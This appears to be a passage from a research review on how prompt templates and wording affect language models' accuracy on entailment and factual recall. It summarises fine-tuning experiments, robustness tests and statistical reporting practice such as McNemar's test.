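A template can also be a grammatical pattern that many different words fit. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) defines a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. The paper reports a model that answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same pattern.

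To find out how this happens, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, using a different sentence pattern for each subject area. Facts about countries, for instance, linked two things with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". At test time, they put each fact into its own area's pattern or another area's. They also replaced the pattern's words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech, or paraphrased the whole sentence. The table gives accuracy for the instruction-tuned models.

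| Wording | 1B: own pattern | other area's | 7B: own pattern | other area's | 13B: own pattern | other area's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

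Moving a fact into another area's pattern lowered accuracy by 41 to 54 points with the exact wording. Replacing words with their antonyms had almost no effect, so the models made little use of the template's meaning. But they can't have relied on parts of speech alone, because accuracy collapsed when random words replaced the originals in the same part-of-speech pattern.

The training data also encouraged this behaviour. Shaib and colleagues deliberately made every template neutral, so apart from the subject, the template was the only clue to whether the answer should be a country or a genre. A model that had learned the data perfectly might well give a different kind of answer when the template changed. An entailment template that is the same for every example gives no clue to the answer.

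They also describe how to distinguish several failures. A model that has memorised whole prompts does well only with the exact wording. One that has memorised which names go together does well in every version, including the nonsensical ones. One that relies on syntax does well with antonyms and random words, but only when the prompt follows the area's own pattern.

They applied this scheme to existing models on E-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations. With synonyms, accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.46 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.44 to 0.21 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.84 to 0.81 for Llama-4-Maverick. OLMo was the only model they could confirm had trained on these data.

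The E-SNLI comparison has a built-in bias. For each item, the researchers counted a template as "in-domain" if the model answered correctly with it and "cross-domain" if it didn't. Synonym versions of templates that worked are likely to do better than synonym versions of templates that failed, whatever the reason for the failure. GPT-4o also scored higher with antonyms (0.89) than with synonyms (0.44), which fits none of the described failures. The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence because the researchers chose the patterns themselves.

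### Small changes to entailment items

Rewording the sentences inside the template is harder, because the new wording has to preserve the entailment. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) replaced a word shared by the premise and hypothesis with the same new word in both, such as "girl" with "woman". This preserves the sentence structure, the word overlap and, nearly always, the label. They made 20 variants of each of 2,222 SNLI problems and tested 13 models that other researchers had fine-tuned on entailment, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

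Average accuracy hardly changed. One version of BERT scored 87.2% on the original problems and 87.4% on the variants. But when Zgreabăn and colleagues counted a problem as correct only if the model got at least 18 of the problem's 20 variants right, BERT's score was 4.5 points below its original accuracy. Across all the models, the difference ranged from 4.3 to 8.6 points.

Some of this loss may come from flawed variants. The researchers checked 100 by hand and judged 91 good. If flaws occur at random at that 9% rate, about 27% of the problems would have more than two flawed variants out of 20. Most flaws seem to have been in grammar or plausibility, though, and a model can still label an awkward sentence correctly.

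The variants also leave many shortcuts intact. A model that relies on word overlap would give the same answer to all 20, so a high score shows that the model's answers don't depend on particular words, but it is only weak evidence that the model has learned entailment.

### Rewriting premises costs more than reordering them

Jiang and Zhai (2026) separated two kinds of rewording in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They described a line of 4 to 1,024 people with premises such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is in front of Carl", then asked about the two people at the ends. In one version they only shuffled the order of the premises. In the other they also rewrote the premises in reverse, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy".

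Shuffling the order changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting the premises lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting.

A shortcut could explain the difference. The person at the front appears in only one premise. If every premise uses "in front of", that person's name always comes first in that premise, so a model can find the answer from the name's position and ignore the relation word. Reversing the premises affects this shortcut, but reordering them doesn't. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that a single premise can reveal the answer, but they didn't test whether the models used name position.

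More reasoning removed most of the errors on both sets of questions. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% on the original questions and 82.6% on the rewritten ones. At medium reasoning effort, it scored 99.4% and 98.8%.

Jiang and Zhai also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B with low-rank adapters on other ordering relations and held out "in front of" and "behind". The tuned models scored 100% on the relations they were trained on, but only 54% to 57% on the held-out pair, about the same as the original model. Guessing would give 50%. Since a balanced yes-or-no test can't be answered perfectly without the premises, the models must have used the relation, but only when it was expressed in familiar words. This result belongs in the top right cell of the table.

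Reinforcement learning on the same base model did better, with 81.2% on the original held-out questions and 75.1% on the rewritten ones. Training rewarded correct answers, with a bonus when the model gave the same answer to different wordings of a problem. The training data also differed, so the improvement may not come from the method.

### One training template or several

Training on one template doesn't always make a model dependent on it. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning 12 models on a single template to produce random numbers that follow a stated distribution. The test prompts added an irrelevant sentence about the weather, turned the request into a question or restated it as structured data. Every fine-tuned model did better with its worst wording than its original version did with its best.

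*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) reports a similar result for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Small models fine-tuned on one prompt stayed accurate on two others, one of which used different answer words.

Entailment may be more sensitive to template wording than film review classification is. A film review contains nearly everything a model needs to classify it, whatever the template. In an entailment question, the template also indicates which sentence is the premise and which is the hypothesis, and a model that confuses them will get every directional item wrong.

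*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes a method that trains models, without labels, to give consistent answers across prompt formats. On RTE and the three rounds of ANLI, a deliberately difficult entailment dataset, training on more formats generally improved both accuracy and agreement on formats held out for testing, except for a small dip in ANLI's third round.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other tasks. They scored answers by their overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on several templates per dataset instead of one raised the score in the worst test template from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3 0.6B. Extra training on a single template didn't match this. But for Llama 3.1 8B, several of the multi-template methods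 lowered the worst-template score.

How the templates were mixed also mattered. The most reliable method used one template per batch, the group of examples used for a single update to the weights. When all the templates for an example shared a batch, they pushed 57% to 64% of the weights in conflicting directions. No method came close to removing the effect of wording, and the gap between the best and worst templates remained between 40% and 57% of performance.

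### Learning by rote first

Memorising can lead to learning, though people often treat the two as rival explanations for a score. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had models memorise invented facts in a meaningless form, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of those facts, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Finally, they asked about all the facts in wordings the models hadn't seen.

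The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which memorised 100 facts about authors and then saw 50 of them once each, all in the same question template.

| Passes through the meaningless form | Recall in that form | Accuracy in the trained question | Accuracy in new wordings | Probability of the answer in new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 38% | 35% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 100% | 94% | 89% | 0.41 |
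| 10 | 100% | 94% | 98% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0.69 |

More rote learning improved later generalisation. After 10 passes, a single fact in a single question template, repeated eight times, was enough for 75% accuracy on new wordings. The model remained unlikely to give the stored name in response to unrelated questions about the subject, so it was not simply producing the name whenever it saw the subject. The effect also carried over to German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

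Many passes through the training data therefore don't prove that a model can handle only the training wording. But Wu and colleagues tested whether the model could retrieve a stored fact in new words, and it had already seen every answer. The model had much more trouble working out something new. When they trained it to reverse some of the "mother" facts, it could reverse only 26% of the others. A model that recalls "Ana was assassinated in Lima" in five wordings has not necessarily learned that assassination entails death.

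### When a rule replaces stored facts

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that separates recall from inference. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented family trees and friendships. Most of the training text gave both directions of each relation, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For a separate set of people, the text gave only one direction.

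The researchers then asked the model about facts the text had stated, about directions of a relation that the text implied but did not state, and about people who appeared only in the test prompt. For the last kind, the model had to complete prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of".

Models trained on 2,000 family trees answered more than 95% of the questions about implied facts but almost none about new people. With 200,000 trees, accuracy on implied facts fell below 5%, but the models became good at completing sentences about new people. To answer a question about an implied fact, a model must remember the stated fact as well as apply the rule. Zhu and colleagues think the larger dataset contained too many names for the model to store, and deeper models did recover much of the lost accuracy. A model can therefore score low on implied facts even if it has learned the rule.

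The number of templates also mattered. In this study, a template is a way of writing a whole family tree as a paragraph, with each sentence in one of four forms. The table shows accuracy on new people when the study used 10,000 family trees.

| Templates per family tree | Inverse relations, such as father and son | Symmetric relations, such as friend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 30.2% | 52.0% |
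| 5 | 66.6% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 97.0% |

With only 2,000 family trees, accuracy on new people stayed near zero however many templates the researchers used, so varied wording helped only when there were enough different facts. The table may also overstate the effect of variety, because each extra template added a paragraph about every family, and ten templates meant about ten times as much text as one. Repeating one paragraph ten times would have been a useful comparison.

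A pretrained GPT-2 showed the same sudden change, but at a different point. It completed 38% of the inverse relations after 30,000 family trees and 99% after 50,000. On a harder rule, that the father of someone's father is their grandfather, its accuracy was still near zero after 50,000 trees and reached 47.6% after 100,000. There is no general number of examples at which a model stops relying on templates and starts using the relation.

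It is also uncertain how much of the relation these models learned. In "A is the father of B. B is the son of", the right answer is always the other name. A model could learn to copy that name regardless of what "father" and "son" mean, and Zhu and colleagues mention this kind of shortcut as a limitation. A shuffled-relation control that changed the premise to "A is the neighbour of B" would help test for this. If the model still completed the sentence with "A" just as confidently, it would be copying.

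### Choosing templates and reporting changes

To teach a model entailment, an experimenter should train it on several templates and keep others for testing. Each template should appear equally often with each label. At least one test template should state the hypothesis before the premise, because the model may have learned to identify them by position. The experimenter should also test the base model on every test template, so that a difficult template isn't mistaken for a failure to generalise.

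The experimenter should report scores for each template, including the worst, but even these averages can hide effects on individual examples. A template may help with one example and hurt another, and the two effects cancel out in the average. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured how much scores on individual examples varied with the template. On average, 54% of the variability came from particular combinations of template and example, and on ANLI it was more than 70%.

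In Jiang and Zhai's results for GPT-5-mini, the gains and losses from rewording nearly cancelled. The model scored 70.0% on the original questions and 72.0% on the rewritten ones. Of 1,800 pairs, it answered 278 correctly only in the original wording and 314 correctly only in the new one, so whether it was right depended on the wording in about a third of pairs. It answered both versions correctly in 54.6% of pairs.

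McNemar's test, which Jiang and Zhai used, checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other. If b items change from right to wrong and c change from wrong to right, the statistic is approximately

(c − b) / √(b + c).

For GPT-5-mini, this is 36/√592, or about 1.5, below the usual cutoff of 1.96. The difference in accuracy is not significant, but individual answers may still change with the wording. The experimenter should therefore report b and c themselves, as well as the share of items answered correctly in every wording.

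Some answers will change even when the wording doesn't, because many models generate text partly at random. Running the original questions twice gives a baseline for these changes. If 33% of the answers change after rewording but only 5% change between identical runs, the rewording probably caused most of the changes. If 30% change between identical runs, very few of the changes can be attributed to the rewording.
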